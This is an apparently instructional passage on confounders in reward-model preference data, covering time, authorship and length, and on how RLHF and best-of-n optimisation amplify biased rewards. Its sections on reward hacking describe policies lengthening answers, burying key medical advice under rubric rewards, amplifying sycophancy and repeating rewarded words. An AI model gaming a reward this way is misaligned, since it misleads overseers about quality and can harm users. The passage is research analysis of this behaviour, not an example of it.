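Both time baselines stayed close to 50%, even in FoodPorn, where the average gap was almost an hour. The network is the more demanding test because it received both posts' full times instead of the difference between them. It could have learned, for example, that a short delay matters more at 9 a.m. than at midnight. In aww, the simpler rule scored 51.7% on 33,000 pairs, which is more than luck would normally produce. The earlier post probably kept a slight advantage there even with a 15-second gap, but that advantage is far too small to explain the content model's 67.1%.

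The test on people checked whether they could use content to pick the text with more votes in a matched pair. If luck and page position decided the votes, nobody could do this, and a matched test would measure nothing. Annotators gave 1,400 judgements and were right in 60% to 73% of cases, depending on the community. The reported margin of error is about 6 points, roughly what 230 independent judgements per community would give. But those judgements covered only 20 pairs in each community, so accuracy on other pairs could differ by more than 6 points.

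### Why author matching is expensive

The author record was a weak predictor in most of the communities, but in RedditLaqueristas, where users post photographs of painted nails, it predicted better than the content model. A score of 66% on those pairs would not show that a reward model could judge the photographs, because the author record alone scores 68.4%.

The obvious way to control for authorship is to pair two posts by the same person. Tan, Lee and Pang did something similar in a 2014 study of wording on Twitter, controlling for both author and topic. Hessel and colleagues decided against it because they would have lost most of their data and had to loosen the control on time. In the pics subreddit, 75% of submissions came from people who had deleted their accounts or posted only once, so those posts could not be paired. Reddit also makes most accounts wait several minutes between posts,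 which rules out a 15-second gap.

It might also have removed something the test should measure, because an author's record may reflect skill at painting nails as well as fame. Separating skill from fame would take an experiment that hides usernames, like the one described earlier.

When author matching is impractical, a developer can still report the author baseline next to the model's accuracy and ensure that no author appears in both the training and test sets. Matching is easy for text written by language models, because the same model can write both responses. RM-Bench does this for most of its prompts.

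The "author" may also be an organisation. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 2.8 million texts with real-world verdicts, such as votes, prizes and acceptances. One task was to predict whether the maintainers of a software project would accept a proposed change to its code. Many projects accept nearly every change, so knowing which project a change was submitted to helps predict the verdict. A predictor that used only each project's acceptance rate had an AUC of 0.794, while a language model that read the proposed changes had an AUC of 0.749. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is chance.

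When the researchers retrained the language model and tested it on projects it had never seen, its AUC fell to 0.584. Some of the drop may instead be due to duplicate texts, because the first split had put copies of some texts in both the training and test data. The researchers retracted the first analysis, which also had other errors, and rebuilt the data.

The new procedure pairs accepted and rejected changes within each project so that the total difference in size, number of files and year is as small as possible. The two changes in a pair may differ by at most 20% in lines of code, by at most two files and by at most one year. The procedure drops changes without a suitable partner, as well as any project whose accepted and rejected changes have median dates more than 12 months apart. Matching within a project is possible because a large project receives many changes, whereas most people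 in pics post only once.

### Pairs in which the later comment won

Unlike the Reddit images, replies to the same comment answer a common prompt, which makes them closer to the preference pairs that train reward models. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, built 133 million pairs from Reddit to train the DialogRPT models. For the pairs that compared human replies, they required the same context, posting times no more than an hour apart, and a minimum gap in feedback. They measured feedback by votes, the number of replies that followed, or the depth of those replies. A reply with more down-votes than up-votes could appear only as the loser.

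An hour may be too long in a busy thread, where early replies attract more feedback. The FoodPorn result shows that a wide window can work in a slow community, but testing a rule that always picks the earlier reply would show whether a given window is too wide. Gao and colleagues included a baseline that used only length, predicting a reply's feedback from the average for training replies of the same length. They also had five judges compare each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies to find out what people prefer when they see no votes.

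The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities, deals with timing differently. According to Stanford's dataset card, it relies on pairs in which the later comment has the higher score. The later comment has had less time to collect votes, so a head start cannot explain its higher score. In the earlier example of 20 votes against 15, this rule would drop the pair instead of mislabelling it.

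The card is inconsistent on this point. The introduction gives the rule as above, and the definition of the field `seconds_difference` agrees with it, giving the number of seconds by which the preferred comment came after the other, always zero or more. But the first selection rule says that the preferred comment was written "no later than" the other, which would select exactly the pairs where a head start could explain the preference. This is probably a mistake, since it also conflicts with the stated reason for using timestamps. Anyone who downloads the data can check which rule was used by comparing the two timestamps in each row with the label.

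The later-winner rule makes each label more trustworthy, but it also means that the later comment wins in every pair, apart from any posted in the same second. A reward model that received the timestamps could learn this shortcut and little else, just as one could learn to rely on the author's identity in the Olmo 3 data.

Leaving out the timestamps helps only if the text contains no trace of them. Suppose that 10% of later comments include a phrase such as "as others have said", compared with 2% of earlier ones, and that the two comments in a pair are otherwise unrelated. Only the later comment has the phrase in 0.10 × 0.98 = 9.8% of pairs, and only the earlier one has it in 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8%. Since the later comment always wins, the phrase is on the winning side in 9.8 out of 11.6 cases, or 84%. The best Bradley-Terry weight for it is

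$$\log\frac{9.8}{1.8} \approx 1.7$$

The reward model would give every response with that phrase a large bonus, although the phrase made no comment better. If the later comment had won only half the time, comments with the phrase would also have won half the time, and the best weight for the phrase would have been zero.

An ordinary test on SHP would not reveal whether a model relies on signs that a comment was posted later, because the later comment wins in the test pairs too. SteamSHP-XL, a three-billion-parameter model trained partly on SHP, reaches 72.8% accuracy on these pairs, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much of it comes from such signs. A better test would use pairs of comments posted a short time apart and include them whether the earlier or later comment won.

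Some texts also contain evidence of how people voted on them. A Reddit user whose comment does well may edit it to thank readers. SHP's selection rules exclude edited posts but do not mention edited comments. Similarly, Spangher and colleagues found proposed code changes with "do not merge" in their titles. Maintainers had accepted only 7% of those changes, compared with 86% overall. The researchers deleted such markers from the titles and kept the changes. They also warn in their appendix that on Stack Overflow and its mathematics counterpart, older answers collect votes and acceptances simply because they have been there longer.

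The Stanford card suggests training on pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score, and reporting accuracy separately for different score ratios. Even a large gap in votes can result from unequal exposure, though.

### Balancing length

Pairs matched on time can still favour long texts. In two of the six image communities, a predictor that used only the caption's length, punctuation and variety of words was right about 56% of the time. Hessel and colleagues noticed that longer, story-like captions did well in those communities.

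*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) adds a step to remove the advantage of length. It pairs stories that Reddit users wrote in response to the same prompt. It excludes stories with fewer than 10 up-votes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens, and pairs whose up-votes differ by less than 25%. Following SHP, it also keeps only pairs in which the later story won. After these filters, the longer story won in 65.25% of the remaining pairs.

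To correct this, they sorted the pairs into 100 buckets by difference in length and removed pairs until the longer story won as often as the shorter one in each bucket. Suppose a bucket holds 200 pairs whose stories differ by 100 to 120 words, and the longer story won in 140 of them. Removing 80 of those 140 at random leaves 120 pairs, 60 won by the longer story and 60 by the shorter, so always picking the longer story is right half the time.

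This is costly. If a bucket *b* contains $L_b$ pairs won by the longer story and $S_b$ won by the shorter, full balancing keeps twice the smaller number. Across all *N* pairs, the share that survives is

$$\frac{2}{N}\sum_b \min(L_b, S_b) \;\le\; \frac{2}{N}\sum_b S_b \;\le\; 2 \times 34.75\% = 69.5\%$$

At least 30.5% of the pairs must therefore be removed. More are removed if the shorter story usually wins in some buckets, because those buckets lose pairs too. The final dataset has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

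Length can still predict the winner even when pairs are balanced on the difference in length. Suppose the longer story wins 70% of the time when both stories are short and loses 70% of the time when both are long. If every bucket has equally many pairs of each kind, the longer story wins half the time in each bucket, but a predictor given both lengths can be right 70% of the time. The baseline should therefore get both word counts, just as the time network got both posting times.

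Fein and colleagues tested the effect of their filters by training one-billion-parameter reward models on less carefully filtered data. Accuracy on the *LitBench* test levelled off at 65% without time pairing, even with 395,000 training pairs. It levelled off at 70% with time pairing but no length balancing, using 1.03 million pairs, and that model usually preferred the longer story. A model of the same size trained on the fully filtered set did better than both, with a ninth as many pairs as the first and less than a twentieth as many as the second.

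The result for length is fairly convincing, because the test pairs are balanced and a preference for long stories could only lower accuracy. The result for time pairing is harder to interpret. The later story wins in every test pair, so a model trained on pairs selected the same way could gain from detecting signs that a story was posted later, as well as from cleaner labels. The comparison datasets also differed in more than one filter. The dataset with 1.03 million pairs seems to have included stories with fewer than 10 up-votes, while the one with 395,000 did not.

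A separate experiment avoids the timing problem because it used new stories with no posting date. Language models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and an eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on the filtered data scored them. When crowd-workers compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt, they preferred the highest-scoring one 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. The reward model had evidently learned something that readers value, but the margin is modest for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories.

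### Looking for shortcuts that nobody listed

A developer can only match on confounders that somebody has thought of. To look for others, Spangher and colleagues have algorithms propose many features that predict the verdicts, then test each one for signs that it is spurious.

A channel test checks whether a feature carries information from outside the text, such as the time of day of a post. One version scrambles the words and checks whether the prediction still works, and another inspects the most predictive short phrases for obvious giveaways. A path test checks whether a feature predicts the verdict only because it is correlated with something else. For example, if horror prompts attract both first-person stories and up-votes, first-person narration could predict up-votes without making stories more popular. Comparing horror stories only with other horror stories would show whether narration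 still predicts up-votes. Finally, a language model judges whether the feature reflects the quality of the work or how the data came about.

To check the audit, the researchers planted false clues, including a footnote mark added to 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the unsuccessful ones. The audit caught all the planted clues, which is encouraging, but a footnote mark is easier to spot than, say, a style typical of famous authors.

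What happens next depends on the feature. If it is present in more than 60% of the data, the researchers stratify, which means fitting models separately within groups that are alike on it, such as stories of similar length. If it is a piece of text that a program can easily delete, such as a signature or a web address, they strip it out. Otherwise they residualise: they predict the model's score from the spurious variables *z* alone and subtract that prediction,

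$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \hat{r}(z)$$

The full model predicted up-votes for Reddit stories with an AUC of about 0.79, which fell by 0.05 after controlling for 70 spurious features. Chance is 0.5, so those features accounted for roughly a sixth of the model's apparent improvement over guessing.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates more of the search. A language model reads texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The system then tests whether each pattern is associated with the labels in one part of the data, corrects for the large number of tests, and repeats the test on another part. To check whether a trained classifier uses a pattern that passes these tests, the system edits the pattern out of individual texts without changing their meaning and measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

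The last stage matters because models don't always use the patterns in the data. The system found ten patterns in a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier BERT used nine of them, and the newer RoBERTa used only six. One pattern that neither model used had an odds ratio of 10, meaning the odds of the associated label were ten times higher when the pattern was present.

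Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search, without its last stage, on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. In the subset that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned features such as length and formatting, mostly in the rejected answers. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the label every time they appeared. This may not be a shortcut, because refusing is often the right answer to a harmful request. This run involved no reward model, so the results show which shortcuts are available in the test set but not whether any reward model uses them.

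The search can find only patterns that fit into a short program, so it misses topic and most aspects of style. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. This could mean that the subset has no shortcuts, or that it has shortcuts the system cannot express.

### When a style-only classifier beats chance

A style-only classifier can detect some differences that such programs miss. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used two of these classifiers to check a benchmark of paired answers written by the same language model. The chosen answer meets a particular user's stated needs, and the rejected answer is written to avoid them. One classifier used only how often each answer contained 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used the number of words and sentences, the average sentence length, the variety of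 words and the amount of punctuation.

The classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best reward model in the study scored 72% to 76%, so style alone gets about half as far above chance. Ma and colleagues conclude that the benchmark contains no usable stylistic shortcut, which is too generous given these results. The benchmark fails the standard that the time baselines met in the image study.

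This does not show that the reward models use style, because the classifiers had trained on pairs from the benchmark and could learn its quirks, whereas the reward models had not. When another language model paraphrased every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. This is good evidence that they do not depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence about length or sentence count, which a paraphrase may change little.

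A classifier that beats chance may also be detecting quality. For example, an answer that addresses a user's needs might use "you" and "your" more often, and both may count as function words. The result is therefore a reason to check which features the classifier uses and to balance those unrelated to what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Adjusting for style on leaderboards

Removing pairs wastes data, and leaderboards that rank chatbots by visitors' votes often use regression instead. They add the differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that each chatbot's rating no longer has to account for them:

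$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma^{\top}(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

Here θ is a chatbot's rating, *x* lists the style features of its response, and γ contains the regression's weights for those features. The leaderboard ranks the chatbots by θ.

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, are equally good, and visitors choose the longer answer 65% of the time. If A's answer is longer in 80% of the comparisons, A wins 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59% of them and looks better. Because A wins only 35% of the time when its answer is shorter, the regression can attribute its whole advantage to length and give both chatbots the same rating.

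Adjusting for length with a formula keeps every vote, but the result depends on the formula being right. If extra words help a short answer and harm a long one, a single weight for length will fit neither case. Removing pairs within buckets requires no assumption about how the effect of length grows.

Regression also cannot distinguish padding from useful content. If A's answers are longer because they cover more of the question, the regression may attribute the visitors' preference for complete answers to length, and A's rating will be too low. Adding a measure of completeness would help, but somebody would first have to judge how complete each answer is.

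### Confounders that remain

Even with careful matching, two comments from the same minute can differ in ways that nobody recorded. For example, Hessel and colleagues could not recover the order in which Reddit had displayed the posts. How much such a difference matters depends on whether it is related to the text.

Lucky early votes make a test less precise without creating a shortcut. If they reverse 20% of the labels regardless of the texts' content, a perfect judge of quality would score only 80%. An irrelevant phrase would still be on the winning side half the time, so a reward model would gain no accuracy by learning it. Fame is a bigger problem because it can create a shortcut. If well-known authors get extra votes and also share a confident style, that style will predict the winner even in pairs perfectly matched on time and length. A test that ignores authorship would then count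 a preference for the style as good judgement.

Researchers can measure people's accuracy on the same pairs, as the image study did, to see whether luck has outweighed the content. This cannot rule out the second problem, because people may recognise and favour the same confident style. Asking new raters to choose between the texts without seeing names or votes removes the direct effect of fame, but it means collecting new labels instead of repairing the old ones.

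Matching also changes what the test measures. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that a model fitted after controlling for length, topic or genre predicts choices among texts that are alike in those respects. A reader's ordinary choice may depend on all three. Many of the pairs dropped to balance a test for length are ones the longer story won, in some cases because it had a fuller plot. High accuracy on the remaining pairs shows that a model can predict choices without using length, but not how well it would predict readers' choices on the site.

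The matched pairs may be unusual in other ways. The pics community had about 2.5 million posts with images from its main hosting site, and the pairs contain at most 88,000 of them. Some of the rest were duplicates, animations or albums, but the 30-second limit also favours busy hours, when posts arrive close together and compete for attention.

Reporting accuracy on both the matched and the original pairs partly answers this objection. A rule that always picks the longer story would score 65.25% on the *LitBench* pairs before balancing and 50% afterwards, while a model that judged the plot well should score clearly above 50% on both sets. Even then, the result applies only to texts like those in the test, and a policy trained against the reward model may soon write quite different ones.

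## What optimisation does with a biased reward

Developers test a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, called an audit distribution. Matched pairs are one kind. Optimisation moves the policy away from that set and towards responses the reward model scores highly. How much each feature changes depends on its weight in the reward, the KL penalty, and how much the feature already varies among the policy's responses.

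### How the reward reweights the policy

The derivation of DPO relied on the best solution to the KL-penalised objective. For a single prompt, with a constant *Z* that makes the probabilities sum to one, that solution is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

Solving this for *r* and substituting it into the objective gives

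$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. At β = 0.5, if one response scores a point higher than another, optimisation multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e², about 7.4.

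Now suppose that a feature *f* has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance *s*² in the starting policy, and that the reward is *af*. The reweighted density is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(f-\mu)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{af}{\beta}\right)$$

This is again a normal distribution with variance *s*², but its mean is μ + *as*²/β. With several jointly normal features and a reward that is linear in them, each feature's mean moves by its covariance with the reward, divided by β:

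$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f, r)}{\beta}$$

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version that does not require normal distributions or a linear reward. For any bounded feature *g*, in the notation used here,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g, e^{r/\beta})}{Z}$$

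They were studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but *g* could also be length or the presence of bold type. When β is large, the formula reduces to the covariance rule above. When β is small, the two can give opposite signs for the change, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards. If a few long answers have extremely high scores, optimisation can make answers longer even though long answers score lower on average.

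### Quality and length in one reward

Suppose the reward is quality plus 0.5 times length. Quality and length are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1 respectively, and β is 0.5.

| | Quality | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the reward | 1 | 0.5 |
| Covariance with the reward | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Rise in the mean | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| Rise in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.0 |
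| Contribution to the reward gain | 0.08 | 0.5 |

Length accounts for 0.5 of the 0.58 gain in reward, or 86%, even though a unit of quality adds twice as much reward as a unit of length. This is because the policy's answers vary much more in length than in quality, which leaves more room to increase length. In this model, each feature's share of the reward gain equals its share of the reward's variance, which for length is 0.25 out of 0.29. Changing β would scale both contributions by the same factor, so length's share would remain 86%.

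Quality still improves here, but by less than the reward suggests. With the same reward model weights, quality would fall if better answers tended to be shorter. If the correlation between quality and length is −0.6, the covariance of quality with the reward is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02. Quality then drops by 0.04 and length rises by 0.76, but the reward still goes up by 0.34, which is reward hacking.

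Best-of-*n* gives a similar result. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 answers has a reward on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each feature rises by that amount times its correlation with the reward (0.93 for length and 0.37 for quality), so the selected answers are about 1.64 standard deviations higher in length and 0.66 higher in quality. This is roughly what reinforcement learning would produce at β = 0.3. Length again accounts for 86% of the gain in reward.

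Shapira and colleagues also give an exact formula for this case. The feature changes by *n* times its covariance with *U*ⁿ⁻¹, where *U* is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. Only the ranking of the responses matters, so multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing, whereas in reinforcement learning it would have the same effect as dividing β by ten.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

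In the Gaussian example with independent features, quality keeps rising however strong the optimisation gets. This doesn't hold for real answers, because the thousandth extra word helps a reader less than the tenth, and the reward model was probably trained on few answers that long.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the eventual decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. For best-of-*n*, they fitted the gold score with

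$$R_{\text{gold}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. In the Gaussian example, quality is exactly proportional to *d*, so *b* is zero. With a positive *b*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and further optimisation is harmful. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier.

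The set-up made thousands of measurements practical, but any shortcut in the gold model counted as quality. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to strong optimisation leading the policy to write kinds of text that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score.

### Length in the first open RLHF experiments

Singhal and colleagues' 2023 study was an early attempt to measure how much of the improvement from RLHF was due to length. It used the reward models described earlier, trained on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. For each task, the researchers trained a policy with PPO, starting from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model already fine-tuned on example answers.

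To separate length from everything else, they sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket. The weighted average of these differences is the reward gain at fixed length. They also trained policies without any reward model, using a score that depended only on how close the answer came to a target length *L*:

$$R_{\text{length}} = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

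The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A simpler comparison was to draw eight answers from the starting model and keep the longest. The win rates in the table are against the starting model, as judged by a panel of OpenAI models prompted to imitate human annotators.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
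| Share of reward gain at fixed length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less certain than it looks because few answers after training were as short as those before it, so the length buckets hardly overlapped. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%. Stack's high figure may partly reflect a length limit, since its answers were already close to the maximum and could not gain much by getting longer. In a bucket comparison, gains from anything that comes with length, including useful content, are also counted as gains from length.

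The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three tasks. Even if the judges favour long answers, that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and beat the starting model 56% of the time, whereas the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty matters because it discourages repetition, so the policy lengthens its answers with description instead. When they removed the penalty on RLCD, the answers grew to 163 tokens and the win rate dropped from 64% to 51%.

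They then tried seven countermeasures. Each cell below gives the average tokens and the win rate against the standard PPO policy, so 50% means no loss of quality according to these judges. A dash means no usable result, usually because the reward did not rise during training.

| Countermeasure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Triple the KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
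| Rescale rewards by their recent mean and spread | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Subtract a length penalty from the reward | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Drop long answers from the updates | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Balance the preference pairs by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Add pairs with an answer to the wrong prompt | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Train on low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

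No intervention worked on every dataset. The clearest success was on Stack, where balancing the pairs by length produced answers that were shorter than the starting model's and still beat standard PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the balanced reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length, and on WebGPT the balanced reward model was right in only 52.6% of pairs. The pairs with mismatched answers, which rank even a rejected answer above an answer to another prompt, improved the Stack policy without shortening its answers.

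The formula predicts that tripling the KL penalty β cuts each rise to a third, but the results only partly match. On WebGPT, the rise in length fell from 130 tokens to 20, but on RLCD it didn't fall at all. Real training stops well before the ideal solution and has a length limit, so the formula is a better guide to which features grow than to how much they grow. The results fit its other prediction better. If the penalty restrains every feature equally, the share of the reward gain at fixed length should stay the same, and it changed little on Stack (53% to 57%) and RLCD (27% to 19%).

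These numbers are now dated, because some open reward models from 2026 hardly favour length among answers to the same prompt. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), policies trained on reward models regularised against length did better than policies trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Optimisation can also shorten answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that a policy rewarded only for its final answer cut its responses almost to nothing, while one with a richer reward and no length penalty wrote longer and longer responses without becoming much more accurate.

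### Longer answers under rubric rewards

Many developers now replace the reward model with a rubric, a checklist of criteria written for each prompt. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but it has not stopped answers from getting longer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, medical answers became 4.1 times as long and scientific answers 2.4 times as long. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, they became 2.8 and 1.6 times as long. Answers grew less with the better judge partly because GPT-4o-mini often gave credit to answers that merely mentioned the right topic.

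The rest of the growth probably comes from the rubrics. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% was on avoiding errors and other faults. As training went on, answers that met more of the presence criteria were longer than other answers to the same prompt (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting the other criteria had no relationship with length. These are correlations, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, but adding text would be an obvious way to raise such a score.

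Judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained policy's longer medical answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness fell by 2.91. The instructions for the comparison without the rubric favoured the original model, because judges were told that a long list with several errors should score lower than a short, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but judges without the instruction might have been more evenly split.

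*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that a four-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics learned to cover many minor points and to bury or miss the main decision, which did more harm than the added length. In one answer, the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters. After training, the policy's answers were four times as long. Its score on the kind of rubric it had trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still only 27.1.

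The paper attributes this to summing the criteria, which gives the same credit for easy and difficult ones. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The reweighting formula supports this explanation. Suppose two criteria carry equal weight, and meeting either one multiplies a response's probability by e. If the policy meets the easy one in 40% of its answers and the difficult one in 2%, those shares rise to 64% and 5% after optimisation. The easy criterion gains 24 percentage points and the difficult one only 3, because the policy rarely produces answers that meet the difficult one and could be reinforced.

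### Which shortcuts a policy can exploit

A policy controls its own text, so it can easily earn a bonus for length, bold type, a confident tone or particular words. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal that favoured them, which was used to train a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality wrote 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The habit also spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor.

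The policy can't change the author or date attached to its responses. If a reward model adds a bonus *c* for a famous name in the author field, and the developer's software fills in the same name for every response from the policy, each weight in the reweighting formula gains the same factor e^(*c*/β), which cancels when *Z* normalises the probabilities. Best-of-*n* also selects the same response as before, because the bonus doesn't change the ranking. The same applies to a date field. The reward model is still biased, but the bias doesn't affect the policy under this kind of optimisation.

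That protection fails if the name or date is part of the response, because the policy can then write whatever byline scores best. It also fails when a developer uses the reward model to choose among texts by different authors, for example to build a training set from forum posts. The bonus then differs between candidates and decides some of the choices, even though no policy is being optimised to earn it.

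More often the reward model has no author field and relies on traces of authorship in the text, which a policy can imitate. A bonus for a medical specialist's style, for example, is informative only as long as specialists alone write that way. A policy can learn the jargon and confident phrasing without learning the medicine, and the more it does so, the less the style indicates whether the answer is right. Signs of timing should behave similarly. If the reward model favours "as others have said", the policy could add that phrase even to the first answer given. This is a prediction from the formula, but the evidence for length and formatting is far stronger.

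The policy can learn only those traces of authorship that the reward model responds to and that sometimes occur in the policy's own samples. A stock phrase is therefore easier to acquire than the judgement of an experienced doctor, which means that the traces easiest to copy are also the least connected with quality.

### When a bias stays small

If a feature is either present or absent, adds *c* to the reward and is unrelated to the rest of the reward, optimisation multiplies the feature's odds by e^(*c*/β). The table shows the share of responses with the feature after optimisation when *c* is 0.5.

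| Share before | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.27% | 13% |

A strong penalty keeps the bias small in both rows. Rarity does too, unless the penalty is weak. In Shapira and colleagues' formula for such features, the change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the feature's starting share, so the share can hardly change at first if the policy almost never or almost always produces the feature. They give the example of a policy that states a fact with high confidence whatever the user believes, and so has almost no sycophantic answers for the reward to amplify.

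If training proceeds in rounds, a feature's initial rarity limits its spread only temporarily. When each round starts from the last round's policy, the feature's odds are multiplied again, so one that began at 0.1% can become more common every time. This may be why bold type spread so much further in Zhang and colleagues' iterative training than in a single round.

The KL penalty restrains quality as well as length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this with rubric rewards. At β = 0.04, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered, but only because the policy had returned to roughly the untrained model's scores on both measures and its response length. Because the penalty restrains good and bad changes alike, it can limit the damage from a biased reward but not correct the bias.

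### Updating the reward during training

A developer can also change the reward as the policy changes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) compares a fixed reward with an updated one in a system where every weight is visible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, in this case 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half addressed to adults and half to children. A simple classifier learned to tell these answers from the policy's own, using eight features that included length, topic, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward was the log of the classifier's probability that an answer was one of the examples.

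In one experiment, the researchers fitted the classifier once and then froze it. It had positive weights on length and on length squared. Ignoring interactions between length and the other features, a 1,480-token answer to an adult had about ten times the odds of being classified as an example as a 574-token answer did. The policy's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the examples averaged only 532. By the end, the classifier nearly always ranked the policy's answers above the real examples, and its AUC for telling them apart was 0.076, far below chance.

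In the other experiment, they kept refitting the classifier on the policy's latest answers. If the policy starts to write more than the examples do, extra length becomes a sign of the policy's own work and stops earning reward. Answer length stayed near 648 tokens and the AUC near 0.54. The table gives win rates against the original model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before either experiment, the policy had trained on the examples directly, which alone gave it a win rate of 79.0%.

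| Features in the reward | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, including length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

With the frozen reward, more training made the policy worse than it was at the start. Refitting prevented this, but so did leaving length out, and without length the two schedules performed about the same. Removing a feature works only if someone has identified it as a problem, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one bias can redirect the optimisation to another. Refitting doesn't require anyone to identify the problem feature, but the classifier can still correct only what its eight features measure. The win rates come from one LLM judge and one training run per condition, so the drop to 58.1% is more convincing than the differences of a point or two.

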